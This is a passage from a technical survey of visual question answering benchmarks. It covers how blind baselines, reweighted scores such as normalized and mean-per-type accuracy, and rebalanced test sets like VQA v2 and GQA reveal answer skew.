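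| Options only | 52.9% |
| Options and question | 58.5% |
| Options and image | 63.8% |
| Options, question and image | 67.1% |

On Visual7W, a model given only the answer options, without the question or the image, could pick the right one more than half the time. Chance is 25%, and people score 96.0%. The way the options were collected probably helped. People who could see the picture wrote the correct answers, and people guessing without it wrote the wrong ones, so the two sets differ in ways a model can learn. On "When" questions, the model scored 74.3% from the options alone, perhaps because most photographs show daytime.

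The full model scored about 57% on questions about colors and shapes, while the version without the image scored 52%. The gap was small even though color is one of the easiest things to see in a photograph, so Jabri and colleagues concluded that their model had mainly learned the dataset's bias.

### How much of the available room the image fills

The VQA v1 network gained 7.36 points from the image. People scored 83.30%, so there were 32.91 points of room above the blind score. The network filled about 22% of it:

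$$\frac{57.75 - 50.39}{83.30 - 50.39} = \frac{7.36}{32.91} \approx 22\%$$

The network and human figures come from different portions of the test, but this probably makes little difference. With the image, the network scored 58.16% on the portion used for the human figures. If its score without the image stayed the same, the result would rise to about 24%. For Visual7W, the same calculation gives (67.1 − 58.5)/(96.0 − 58.5), or 23%.

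The average covers large differences between question types. With the image, the VQA v1 network closed 31% of the gap between question-only and human accuracy on "other" questions, 12% on yes/no questions and only 4% on number questions.

This measure depends on the human score, which can vary widely with the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people 960 questions from ten recent benchmarks and varied how long they saw the image and whether they read the question first. Within a single benchmark, accuracy differed by up to 24 points between conditions. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers introducing benchmarks and found that 52 had no human score, so this measure can't be calculated for about half of them.

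### Why subtracting the blind score does not work

The vision-blind gap is a model's score with the image minus its score without it. The gap can understate how many questions the model can answer by looking, because the model may be able to see some of the answers it can also guess. For example, a model that guesses a tree is green without the image may also be able to see that it is green.

Suppose the VQA v1 network could see the answer on a share v of the questions, where it scored as well as people do, and guessed the others as successfully as it did when blind. Its total score would then be

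$$57.75 = 83.30\,v + 50.39\,(1 - v)$$

which gives v = 22%, the same figure as before. In this scenario, looking earned 0.22 × 83.30, or about 19 points, not 7.36. The gap is smaller because the network would have guessed many of those answers anyway. The scenario is invented, and nothing in the two scores shows whether it is right. A network that used the image only when guessing failed could have produced the same scores.

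The gap is also a net figure, because an image can make a model change a lucky guess to a wrong answer. This must have happened to the simpler VQA v1 network on "How many" questions, where its score fell by more than three points with the image. A gap of eight points could mean that the image corrected eight answers in a hundred and spoiled none, or that it corrected 28 and spoiled 20.

Experiments on text show that models can use the whole input even when part of it is enough for a good score. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used a dataset on which a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70% and one that saw both sentences scored 91%. They picked examples that a model given only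 part of the input had answered correctly, many of them from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed.

A model relying on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old answer. The full model gave the new answer 76% to 90% of the time in five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows", so it did not use the premise equally well in every case. A high blind score therefore shows that a model could ignore the image and still score well. A similar test, with the question fixed and the image changed, is needed to find out whether it does ignore the image.

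### What a low blind score can miss

A blind test can detect only patterns in the question and options. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding code letters to pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. For example, A in the premise meant "follows" if the hypothesis contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F, and "neither" if it contained D. They assigned the other letters so that a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its letter, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

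Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in real data. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.10%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised its score to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". A person couldn't tell from "camera" whether a boy is crying, but children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling, so the model correctly answered "contradicts".

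In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. All seven scored near chance without the image, so POPE requires vision by the usual standard. But deleting three quarters of the image data passed to the language model lowered two of the models' scores by only about three points.

Lan and colleagues also took questions whose answer was "yes" and blacked out the object itself. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the larger models, said "yes" to 96% of these questions before the change and 90% after. The black patch kept the object's outline, which may have helped. When the researchers covered the whole rectangle around the object, the figure was 74%. The rest of the scene was apparently often enough for the model to answer "yes". A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely. This is object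 skew too, because the model benefits from knowing which objects usually appear together. A blind test cannot detect it, because the model needs the image to recognize the scene.

### Blind tests of large multimodal models

Current models are trained on a large part of the internet, so they can guess far more than the networks of 2015 could. *Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested models built with 23 different vision components and compared three scores: their average with the image, their average without it, and the score from random guessing. On four benchmarks, including MMMU (college-level exam questions) and MathVista (mathematics), the image added less than five points. On TextVQA and GQA, the scores without the image were nearly 40 points above random guessing.

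Tong and colleagues interpreted the small gaps as a sign that those four benchmarks may depend little on the image. A small gap can also mean that the models used the image poorly. On VQA v1's number questions, seeing the image raised the network's score by 2 points and people's by 58, so those questions did need it. Random guessing is a weak comparison for free-form questions, since a random pick from thousands of answers scores almost nothing. The per-type majority baseline would show how much of the 40 points came from knowing the common answers.

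On MMVP, another of the benchmarks, the blind models did worse than random guessing. This may be partly due to the scoring, which gives credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. If the two questions have the same wording but different answers, a blind model that gives the same answer to both gets no credit, while random guessing sometimes gets both right.

More recent models keep much of their accuracy without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three general and three medical, and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

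These ratios include points that anyone would get by chance. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score c from both sides of the ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

A model that scores 80% with the image and 60% without it keeps 75% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing among four options from both scores lowers this figure to (60 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 64%. With two options, it falls to 33%. For one small model, the uncorrected figures on BLINK and MathVerse were almost the same, at 83% and 85%. After the correction they were 27% and 66%, so most of the accuracy the model kept on BLINK came from chance.

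Counting every question that at least one of several models answers correctly without the image is misleading, because one of them will often be right by chance. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a test in which at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. If five models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 97% of the time on a yes/no question and 76% of the time on a question with four options. The paper warns that its yes/no and multiple-choice counts provide little information for this reason.

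Blind scores also depend on whether a model guesses. GPT-5.5 gave an empty reply to 79% of the blind questions in that test. Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, did not tell the models that the images were missing, and the models often described images that did not exist. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 there was no image and asked it to guess, its score fell markedly. A low blind score may therefore only mean that the model did not answer or guessed cautiously.

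Some new benchmarks are hard to score well on by guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on its 522 tasks with the images or video and 6.6% without them. Without the visuals, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four all three times. Random guessing on 77 two-choice questions, with three attempts at each, would give a similar pattern, with about 67 passed at least once and ten passed every time. On one task, about which side of a player a hockey puck passed, the model guessed correctly without the visuals but was wrong on all three attempts with them.

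### World knowledge and benchmark frequencies

A blind model can answer correctly by using facts about the world or patterns in the benchmark, which Brown and colleagues call knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts. Knowledge-based shortcuts work fairly well for questions like "How tall is the refrigerator?" because refrigerators are about the same height everywhere. Answering "2" to every counting question in the video benchmark VSI-Bench is a statistical shortcut, and it is correct over half the time.

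Comparing language models of different sizes helps to tell the two apart, because larger models usually know more. In Brown and colleagues' comparison of three sizes of one model, blind scores rose with size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. This suggests that knowledge explains much of the blind success on MMMU, where even the older GPT-4o could answer about half of the multiple-choice questions without the image.

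Training a model on one benchmark and testing it on another can also help separate knowledge of the world, which should carry over, from knowledge of the first benchmark's frequencies. Jabri and colleagues tested a version of their model that saw only the question and answer options. It scored 58.5% on Visual7W when trained there, but 41.1% when trained on VQA v1. Its advantage over chance fell by about half, from 33.5 points to 16.1. On "When" questions, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 32.9%. Some of the drop may reflect less training on certain kinds of questions, because the two datasets contain different mixtures.

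Asadi and colleagues found a stronger case in ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model, released a year before the benchmark, on the public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, although the multimodal models and radiologists could see the X-rays. A model that small is unlikely to know more medicine than either group, so its advantage must have come mainly from patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written.

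Large models may learn some of these patterns even if no one deliberately trains them on a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt significantly raised models' accuracy on questions asked without the image. They suspect that the models had learned the structure of public datasets, and perhaps some of the test questions, from their training data.

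## Scores that give rare answers more weight

A benchmark can give less credit for guessing by changing how it averages scores, while keeping the same questions. Plain accuracy counts every question equally, so the most common types of question determine most of the score. In VQA v1, improving by 15 points on questions beginning "Is" or "Are" raises overall accuracy by more than five points, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly adds only 4.1 points. Kafle and Kanan made this comparison in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* and proposed four other ways to average.

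### Averaging by type and by answer

Mean-per-type accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each question type. With T types, and acc<sub>t</sub> for the accuracy on type t, the ordinary (arithmetic) version is

$$\text{arithmetic mean-per-type} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{acc}_t$$

A type with 500 questions then counts as much as one with 500,000. The harmonic version is

$$\text{harmonic mean-per-type} = \frac{T}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} 1/\text{acc}_t}$$

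The harmonic mean is close to the lowest scores. A model that scores 90% on one type and 10% on another has an arithmetic mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. If it scores zero on any type, its harmonic mean is zero.

Both versions still let a model do well within a type by giving the common answers. Normalized accuracy deals with this by computing accuracy separately for each distinct correct answer and then averaging. If A<sub>t</sub> is the set of correct answers in type t, and acc<sub>t,a</sub> is the accuracy on the questions in that type whose correct answer is a, then

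$$\text{normalized acc}_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t}\text{acc}_{t,a}$$

Putting these figures into the two formulas above gives the arithmetic and harmonic normalized mean-per-type. Other fields call the normalized accuracy within one type "balanced accuracy" or "macro recall".

Suppose a test has one question type and 100 questions. The answer to 80 of them is A, and four other answers are correct for five questions each. A model gets every A question right and one in five of the others, so its plain accuracy is (80 + 4)/100 = 84%. Its normalized accuracy is

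$$\frac{1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2}{5} = 36\%$$

A program that always answers A scores 80% on the plain measure and 20% on the normalized one. In general, if the questions have n different correct answers among them, a program that always gives one of those answers scores 1/n on the normalized measure, however common that answer is.

Normalizing makes no difference if every answer is correct equally often. *ORIC* (2025), a yes/no benchmark about objects in unexpected settings, notes that this applies to its own questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Normalizing also makes no difference if no two questions in a test share an answer.

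### The loss of precision

In the example, each of the 20 questions with a rare answer is worth one point of plain accuracy but four points of normalized accuracy, because five questions share a fifth of the score. Luck on those questions therefore matters four times as much. If the model is certain to get the A questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the others, the standard errors are

$$\text{plain: } \frac{\sqrt{20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}}{100} \approx 1.8 \text{ points} \qquad \text{normalized: } \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{5}} \approx 7.2 \text{ points}$$

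Getting the normalized figure back down to 1.8 points would take 16 times as many questions with rare answers, 320 instead of 20.

How much this added noise matters depends on what the score is for. The model beats the program that always answers A by four points on the plain measure and 16 on the normalized one, and both leads are about 2.2 standard errors. Normalizing increases the lead and the noise by the same factor, so the model is no harder to distinguish from the program. An improvement on the common answer is much harder to detect, because four more correct A questions would add four points to plain accuracy but only one to normalized accuracy, which is far less than the noise.

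Real tests are usually worse than this example because some rare answers are much rarer than others. An answer with only one test question scores either 0% or 100%, yet counts as much as an answer with thousands.

### TDIUC

Kafle and Kanan tried these scores on a dataset they built for the purpose, the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC). It has 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 images, in 12 types that include counting, naming a sport and saying what an object is for. One type is "absurd" questions about objects that are not in the picture, where the only correct answer is "does not apply".

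People wrote about 22% of the questions in TDIUC. Most of these came from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, with another 49,990 from VQA v1 and 937 from trained volunteers. Programs generated the rest from templates, mainly using COCO's object labels. The question types are extremely uneven in size, partly because some are easy to generate. Questions about whether an object is present make up 40% of the dataset and absurd questions another 22%, but only 521 questions ask what an object is for. This makes TDIUC a good test of the scores, but the imbalance they correct comes partly from the templates rather than from crowd workers.

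The table shows results for two ways of guessing and four models. The first row is for an oracle that is given each question's type and outputs the most common answer for that type. MLP is a fairly simple network. MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling) combines the question and image in a more complex way, and MCB-A is a version that can also focus on parts of the image. RAU (recurrent answering units) processes a question in several steps.

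| | Plain | Mean-per-type, arithmetic | Normalized, arithmetic | Mean-per-type, harmonic | Normalized, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per type | 51.15 | 31.11 | 15.63 | 17.53 | 0.83 |
| Question only | 62.74 | 39.31 | 21.46 | 25.93 | 8.42 |
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 31.36 | 42.80 | 9.46 |
| MCB | 79.20 | 65.75 | 39.81 | 58.03 | 24.77 |
| MCB-A | 81.86 | 67.90 | 42.24 | 60.47 | 27.28 |
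| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 41.04 | 59.00 | 23.99 |

The oracle's score falls from 61% of RAU's on the plain measure to 38% on the arithmetic normalized one. That normalized score, 15.63, comes mostly from how the question types are defined. Absurd questions have only one possible answer, so the oracle gets all of them right, which adds 100/12 = 8.3 points. Questions about whether an object is present have two equally common answers and add 4.2 points. The other ten types together add about three.

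For MCB-A, the effect of normalizing varies widely between types:

| Question type | Plain | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the kind of object | 85.54 | 23.22 |
| Recognizing the scene | 93.06 | 38.53 |
| Counting | 51.01 | 20.80 |
| Naming the sport | 92.77 | 75.38 |
| Saying whether an object is present | 93.64 | 93.64 |

Plain accuracy makes naming the kind of object look easy, but 25 of the task's 385 answers cover more than 80% of its questions. MCB-A does well on those 25 and badly on most of the others, so its score falls when rare answers get more weight. Some of this drop may not reflect a real weakness, since a rare answer can be an unusual word for a common thing. By contrast, sport questions have only 12 different answers in the whole dataset, and MCB-A does well on most of them.

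### Changes in the ranking

RAU beats MCB-A by 2.40 points on plain accuracy but loses on all four corrected scores. Its lead comes from the absurd questions, where it scores 96.08% and MCB-A scores 84.82%. Those questions make up 22% of the dataset, so that difference alone accounts for about 2.5 points of plain accuracy. MLP's lead over the more sophisticated MCB on plain accuracy has the same cause.

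The evidence that MCB-A is better is weak for one of the four scores, arithmetic mean-per-type, where it leads by only 0.09 points. The tiny question type about what objects are for makes up one twelfth of that average, and MCB-A scores 35.09% on it against RAU's 31.58%. Those percentages are consistent with a test portion of 171 such questions, of which MCB-A got 60 right and RAU 54. If so, MCB-A would have lost its lead by getting two more of these questions wrong, in a test of about half a million questions.

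The normalized lead of 1.20 points is more convincing, because MCB-A is ahead on nine of the 12 question types. It is still ahead when the score leaves out questions about what objects are for.

*Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models* (2019) later compared six models and found a larger change. The Relation Network, which compares every pair of image regions, came third on TDIUC by plain accuracy (84.61%) but last on both arithmetic corrected scores (65.06% and 35.75%). The top two models were the same on all three measures, though the winner's lead grew from 2.05 points to 5.87 after normalizing.

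Normalized scores from different research groups may not be comparable. The winning model in that comparison had a plain accuracy of 86.86% and a normalized score of 46.52%. *BLOCK* (2019) reports a slightly lower plain accuracy for its model, 85.96%, but a normalized score of 58.36%. This normalized score is 16 points above the best earlier result, though the gain in plain accuracy was only 1.7 points.

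Farazi, Khan and Barnes (2020), in *Accuracy vs. Complexity*, compared eight ways of combining the question and image. Apart from a very weak baseline, all of them scored between 81.9% and 84.3% on the plain measure. Their normalized scores ranged from 53.4% to 65.3%, except for MCB, which had 42.5%. The MCB figures are almost identical to those for MCB-A in the original TDIUC paper, so Farazi and colleagues probably copied them from there instead of scoring the model themselves. If so, the gap of at least 10.9 points between MCB and the other six may arise because their software treats rare answers differently from the original paper's, for example by leaving out answers that are not on the model's fixed list.

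The 65.3% is also odd. The method that got it is a special case of another method in the comparison, which scored 53.4%. Their plain scores were only half a point apart, so the larger gap here could be real or a mistake.

### Why models miss rare answers

A model may get rare answers wrong because it has seen too few examples of them, because the questions are harder, or because it has learned that common answers are a safer guess. Kafle and Kanan tried to separate these explanations with TDIUC-Tail, the part of TDIUC whose answers each occur fewer than 1,000 times. It has 46,590 training questions and 22,065 test questions. They trained MCB once on all of TDIUC and once on TDIUC-Tail alone, then tested both versions on TDIUC-Tail. The figures are plain accuracies:

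| Question type | Trained on everything | Trained on rare answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 6.83 | 84.34 |
| Counting | 4.87 | 29.83 |
| Naming the sport | 71.61 | 93.74 |
| Naming the kind of object | 63.90 | 75.89 |
| Saying what an object is for | 16.67 | 17.59 |
| All questions | 38.55 | 50.11 |

The version trained on everything was trained on the same rare examples and more than a million others, but it did worse on every type. So a shortage of examples can't fully explain the problem, at least for color. Kafle and Kanan concluded that MCB can learn rare answers but is biased toward common ones because this raises its overall accuracy.

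The experiment probably exaggerates how well the model can recognize rare things, because training only on rare answers also shortens the list of possible answers. TDIUC has 16 colors, and only some of them occur fewer than 1,000 times, so a model trained without "white" as an answer has far fewer ways to be wrong. It would also get every question whose answer is "white" wrong. The 84% shows that MCB can distinguish the rare colors from one another, but doesn't show that it can distinguish them from the common ones. Restricting the version trained on all answers to only the rare ones during testing would help show how much of the gain comes from the shorter list.

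Even with this advantage, the model got half of the TDIUC-Tail questions wrong. A preference for common answers explains only part of its errors on questions about counting and what objects are for.

### Objections to reweighting

The most practical objection to these scores is noise, which has affected real comparisons between models. *Question Type Guided Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2018) tested two models on TDIUC whose plain accuracy was almost equal, at 85.03% and 84.97%. The second was ahead by 0.58 points on mean-per-type accuracy, mostly because it got about nine more questions right in the type about what objects are for.

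*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) gives a more extreme case from outside VQA, in photographs of damaged power lines. A vision-language model beat a vision-only one by 2.01 points when the seven defect classes counted equally, but the whole lead came from one class, peeling paint. Another class had only five test images. The vision-only model got three right and the other model none, a 60-point gap that moved the seven-class average by 8.6 points. The paper's remedy is to print each class's contribution beside every such average, so that readers can see which classes produce a lead.

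Another remedy is statistical pooling, which pulls each group's score towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group has fewer examples. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how foods taste, applied pooling to 24 categories of 5 to 18 products each. This removed about 91% of the differences between categories, leaving the results close to the ordinary average. Pooling reduces noise, but with groups this small it also undoes most of the reweighting.

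Researchers must also decide what counts as a question type, and their choice can determine which model scores higher. RAU leads MCB-A, 71.2% to 70.9%, when the published TDIUC scores are re-averaged without the type about what objects are for, but MCB-A leads by 1.1 points when the absurd questions are left out instead. Normalized accuracy also depends on wording, since it counts "couch" and "sofa" as two answers if the dataset contains both.

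Plain accuracy also weights each question type by the number of questions that workers or templates happened to produce, and nobody chose those numbers as a measure of importance. Publishing the score for every type, rather than only an average, lets readers apply their own weights.

Another objection is that users will not meet rare and common answers equally often. If 80% of the questions people ask have the answer A, then 84% is a better estimate than 36% of how often the model in the example will help them. Kafle and Kanan reply that reweighting at least leaves the questions alone, while balancing the data itself "undermines the natural statistics of the real-world". But crowd-written questions are not a good sample of what users ask. The blind app users whose questions make up VizWiz, for example, asked a far smaller share of yes/no questions than VQA v1's workers did. Developers of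 such an app who know how often users ask each type of question can weight the accuracy on each type by its frequency.

The objection is stronger when people use the score to train a model as well as to test it. To maximize plain accuracy, a model should give the answer with the highest probability given the image and question. To maximize normalized accuracy, it should divide that probability by how common the answer is within the type:

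$$\text{best answer} = \arg\max_a \frac{P(a \mid \text{image, question})}{P(a \mid \text{type})}$$

In the worked example, A is correct 80% of the time and B 5% of the time. Suppose the picture is blurred and the model can rule out everything except A and B. It should then answer B whenever B has more than a 5.9% chance of being right, because 0.059/0.05 is about equal to 0.941/0.80. Someone using the model would get a lot of wrong answers. Kafle and Kanan suggest that it may be useful to optimize a system for normalized accuracy before deploying it, but this seems sensible only if missing a rare answer is much worse than missing a common one. (GQA leaves accuracy as it is and publishes a separate score for how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the correct one.)

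### Use in later benchmarks

Researchers working on TDIUC adopted mean-per-type accuracy more readily than the normalized version. *CQ-VQA* (2020), for instance, says that overall accuracy is a poor measure when some question types are much more common than others. Its metrics include both mean-per-type scores but neither normalized one. *Improved RAMEN* (2021) also uses mean-per-type accuracy for TDIUC.

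Some VQA benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 also average by type, often under another name. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell who is speaking to whom in a video. Its main score, "task-macro accuracy", weights 12 tasks equally, which is the same calculation as arithmetic mean-per-type. The best model tested without extra training, Gemini-4-Argon, scored 66.35%. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) divides the weight equally between images, audio and video, then equally between the tasks within each, so a task counts for more if its medium has fewer tasks.

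Other designers keep the plain average even when their categories are very uneven in size. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, wrote 2,876 questions that people find easy, and two of the seven categories contain 70.9% of them. They chose not to discard valid questions to balance the categories. Their main score is the share of all questions that a model gets right at least once in three attempts, and they also report a score for each category. GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score, 65.6%, but its category scores range from 31.7% to 83.4%. Equal weights would be risky for the smaller groups of questions within these categories, because every model's score on three of the groups in the semantic recognition category is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each has only ten questions.

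Normalizing by answer is most practical when there are few possible answers. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (2026) tests whether models can tell how well someone performs an exercise. It computes balanced accuracy for each exercise, then averages the results, which is the same calculation as arithmetic normalized mean-per-type.

A similar correction, macro-F1, can miss the skew entirely on multiple-choice tests. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports it beside accuracy on several benchmarks. For each answer, macro-F1 combines how often the model gives that answer when it is correct with how often the answer is correct when the model gives it, then averages the results over all answers. On POPE the answers are "yes" and "no", so the score can reveal that a model says "yes" too often. On benchmarks with lettered options, each letter is treated as a separate answer, so the score can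 reveal a preference for B over C. It would not penalize a model for always choosing "books" in CV-Bench's depth questions, because the position of "books" changes from one question to the next.

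## Test sets rebuilt to spread out the answers

Designers can reduce the skew by changing the test itself rather than how its scores are averaged. They can add images for which the common answer is wrong, or delete some of the questions that have common answers. Goyal and colleagues added images to turn VQA v1 into VQA v2, and GQA's designers deleted questions for their 2019 benchmark. Both methods reduce the skew, but a model that never sees the images can still score over 40% on either benchmark.

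### Pairing each question with a second image

For each question in VQA v1, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph that resembled the original but had a different answer. If the answer is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, a program that sees only the question must get one of them wrong.

An image-recognition network picked out the 24 photographs most similar to the original photograph. A worker saw these with the question and the original answer, and chose one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Anything the question assumed had to be true of the new photograph, so "What is the woman doing?" required a photograph with a visible woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common reply became its answer.

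This also works against visual priming, because nobody wrote the question with the second photograph in mind.

Workers found about 479,000 second photographs for VQA v2, and these needed almost 4.8 million new answers. With the original questions and a few extra ones for the test, the dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

Workers rejected all 24 photographs for 22% of the questions, or about 135,000. Sometimes the object in the question was so small that similar-looking photographs did not contain it. In other cases the answer hardly ever varies, as with "What color is the banana?" Showing more photographs might have helped, but Goyal and colleagues doubted that COCO had any in which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" was "yes". Pairing therefore tends to fail on the questions whose answers are easiest to guess, and these stay in VQA v2 without a counterexample.

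In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers gave the same answer as before, either because people disagreed about the photograph or because the worker who picked it made a mistake.

These two failures leave a lot of room for guessing. Of every 100 original questions, 22 have no second photograph, about seven have one with the same answer, and 71 have one with a different answer. The first two groups make up the 29% of questions that *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) describes as not covered. The 100 questions become 178 image-question pairs. A program that knew all the original answers and repeated them for the second photographs would be right on about 107 of the 178, or 60%. It would have scored 50% if every question had a second photograph with a different answer.

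### Why pairing helps most with yes/no questions

When a question has only two possible answers, every successful pair contains one of each, so the answers come out exactly even. With more possible answers, the result depends on which second answers the workers happen to find. Suppose an answer is correct for a share s of the original questions, and is the new answer for a share r of the others. If every question gets a partner, its share becomes

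$$s' = \frac{s + (1 - s)\,r}{2}$$

For yes/no questions, the paired image always has the opposite answer, so "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time. Other questions have more possible answers, so the effect of pairing depends on which images workers choose. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the sport questions in VQA v1. If workers paired 30% of the other sport questions with a tennis photograph, its share would fall to (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.30)/2 = 29%. If they paired more than about 70% that way, its share would rise. Pairing guarantees only that no answer is correct more than half the time.

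"Tennis" and "baseball" became less dominant in VQA v2, with "baseball" slightly ahead of "tennis", and sports such as skiing and soccer became more common. This helps explain the 56% rise in entropy within question types. However, the scores of models that see only the question suggest that pairing made answers harder to guess much more for yes/no questions than for the rest. The question-only network scored 78.41% on yes/no questions in VQA v1, and a similar network scored 67.01% in VQA v2. On number questions the score fell only from 34.68% to 31.55%, and on "other" questions from 30.03% to 27.37%.

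The 67.01% is well above 50% partly because of the lenient scoring rule, under which always answering "yes" still scores 61.20% on the yes/no questions in VQA v2.

### What happened to accuracy

Goyal and colleagues trained and tested several models on both versions of the dataset. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, was the best of them:

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
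|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Similar network with the image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| MCB's lead over question only | 12.15 | 12.82 | 14.61 | 16.13 |

Models trained on VQA v1 lost six or seven points when tested on VQA v2, whether or not they used the image. The drop was probably much larger on the new photographs, because more than half of the v2 test material comes unchanged from v1. If the models scored the same as before on the old photographs, the question-only network would have scored about 33% on the new ones, and MCB about 46%. Some of MCB's loss could also have come from difficulty telling similar photographs apart, but this can't explain the question-only network's loss.

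The half-size training set separates the effect of balancing from the effect of extra data, since VQA v2 has almost twice as many training questions as VQA v1. MCB led the question-only network by 12.2 points on VQA v1, by 14.6 with the half-size VQA v2 training set, and by 16.1 with the full set. Balancing therefore explains about 2.4 points of the 3.9-point increase, and extra data explains the rest. The extra data improved MCB's accuracy by 3.1 points and the question-only network's by 1.5.

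MCB's lead over the simpler networks also reflects its better design and image features. A fairer comparison is between the question-only network and the similar network that also takes the image as input. With training sets of similar size, balancing widened the gap between these two from 6.2 points to 7.8, so it made the image slightly more useful to a simple network too.

Balancing made it easier to distinguish better models from worse ones on yes/no questions. On VQA v1, the top four entries in the 2016 challenge were within 0.15 points of one another on these questions. Goyal and colleagues also tested HieCoAtt, another model that can focus on parts of the image. MCB led HieCoAtt on yes/no questions by 1.2 points on VQA v1, but by 4.0 points after training on the half-size version of VQA v2. Its lead on "other" questions hardly changed, going from 5.6 points to 5.3.

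### Scoring both images together

Pairs also allow a stricter score that gives credit only when a model answers correctly for both photographs. HieCoAtt got both right for 17.7% of pairs after training on VQA v2, although its ordinary accuracy was over 50%. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9% after training on VQA v1.

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses this kind of score on pairs that take much less human work to make. It starts with pairs of photographs whose captions confuse CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. ChatGPT uses the captions to write questions whose answers differ between the two photographs, and two people check each result. Each group has two photographs and two questions, so a model that gives the same answer for both photographs, or for both questions, gets one of the two wrong. A version of GPT-3.5 that was not given the images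 still scored at chance after training on half of the benchmark.

The best of the 55 models tested, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, answered correctly 86.1% of the time but was right for both photographs on only 73.4% of questions. On the same two measures, people scored 97.5% and 94.6%, and random guessing scores 50% and 25%.

Many of the errors came from a preference for one answer. When the researchers made GPT-4o give different answers for the two photographs, its score on pairs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Part of that rise is automatic, because random guessing scores 50% once the two answers have to differ. But a score of 94.0% means GPT-4o could usually tell which photograph suited which answer. Requiring different answers doesn't help a user who asks about one photograph at a time.

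NaturalBench uses pairs of photographs that an earlier model had confused, so its photographs are unusual. Its scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would be right about ordinary photographs.

### Deleting questions in GQA

Hudson and Manning generated GQA's questions with a program, whereas crowd workers wrote the questions in VQA v1. But the program used human-written descriptions from Visual Genome, which list the objects in each photograph, their attributes and how they relate to one another. About half of the program's 524 question patterns also came from VQA v1 questions.

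Because the program wrote the questions, it could record exactly what each one was about. "What color is the apple?" gets the global label "color" and the local label "apple-color". Hudson and Manning grouped the questions by these labels and reduced the skew first within the global groups, then within the local ones.

In each group, the algorithm goes through the answers from most to least frequent. At step i, the i most frequent answers are the head and the rest are the tail. If c<sub>j</sub> is the number of questions with the j-th most frequent answer, the algorithm removes questions from the head until

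$$\frac{c_1 + \dots + c_i}{c_{i+1} + \dots + c_n} \le b$$

where b is a bound that the designers choose. The algorithm also limits the ratio between each answer's count and the next one's, so that the answers stay in the same order. Red can become less dominant among apples but must remain the most common color.

Here is a simplified example with 1,000 invented questions about the color of apples and a bound of 2:

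| Answer | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 800 | 400 | 160 |
| green | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| yellow | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| brown | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| pink | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |

At step 1, there are 800 red apples and 200 others, a ratio of 4, so the algorithm removes 400 of the red ones. At step 2, red and green apples together outnumber the rest by 500 to 100. The algorithm reduces their combined total to 200, removing the same proportion of each. Step 3 would reduce the yellow apples to about 19, fewer than the brown ones, so the rule about order stops the process.

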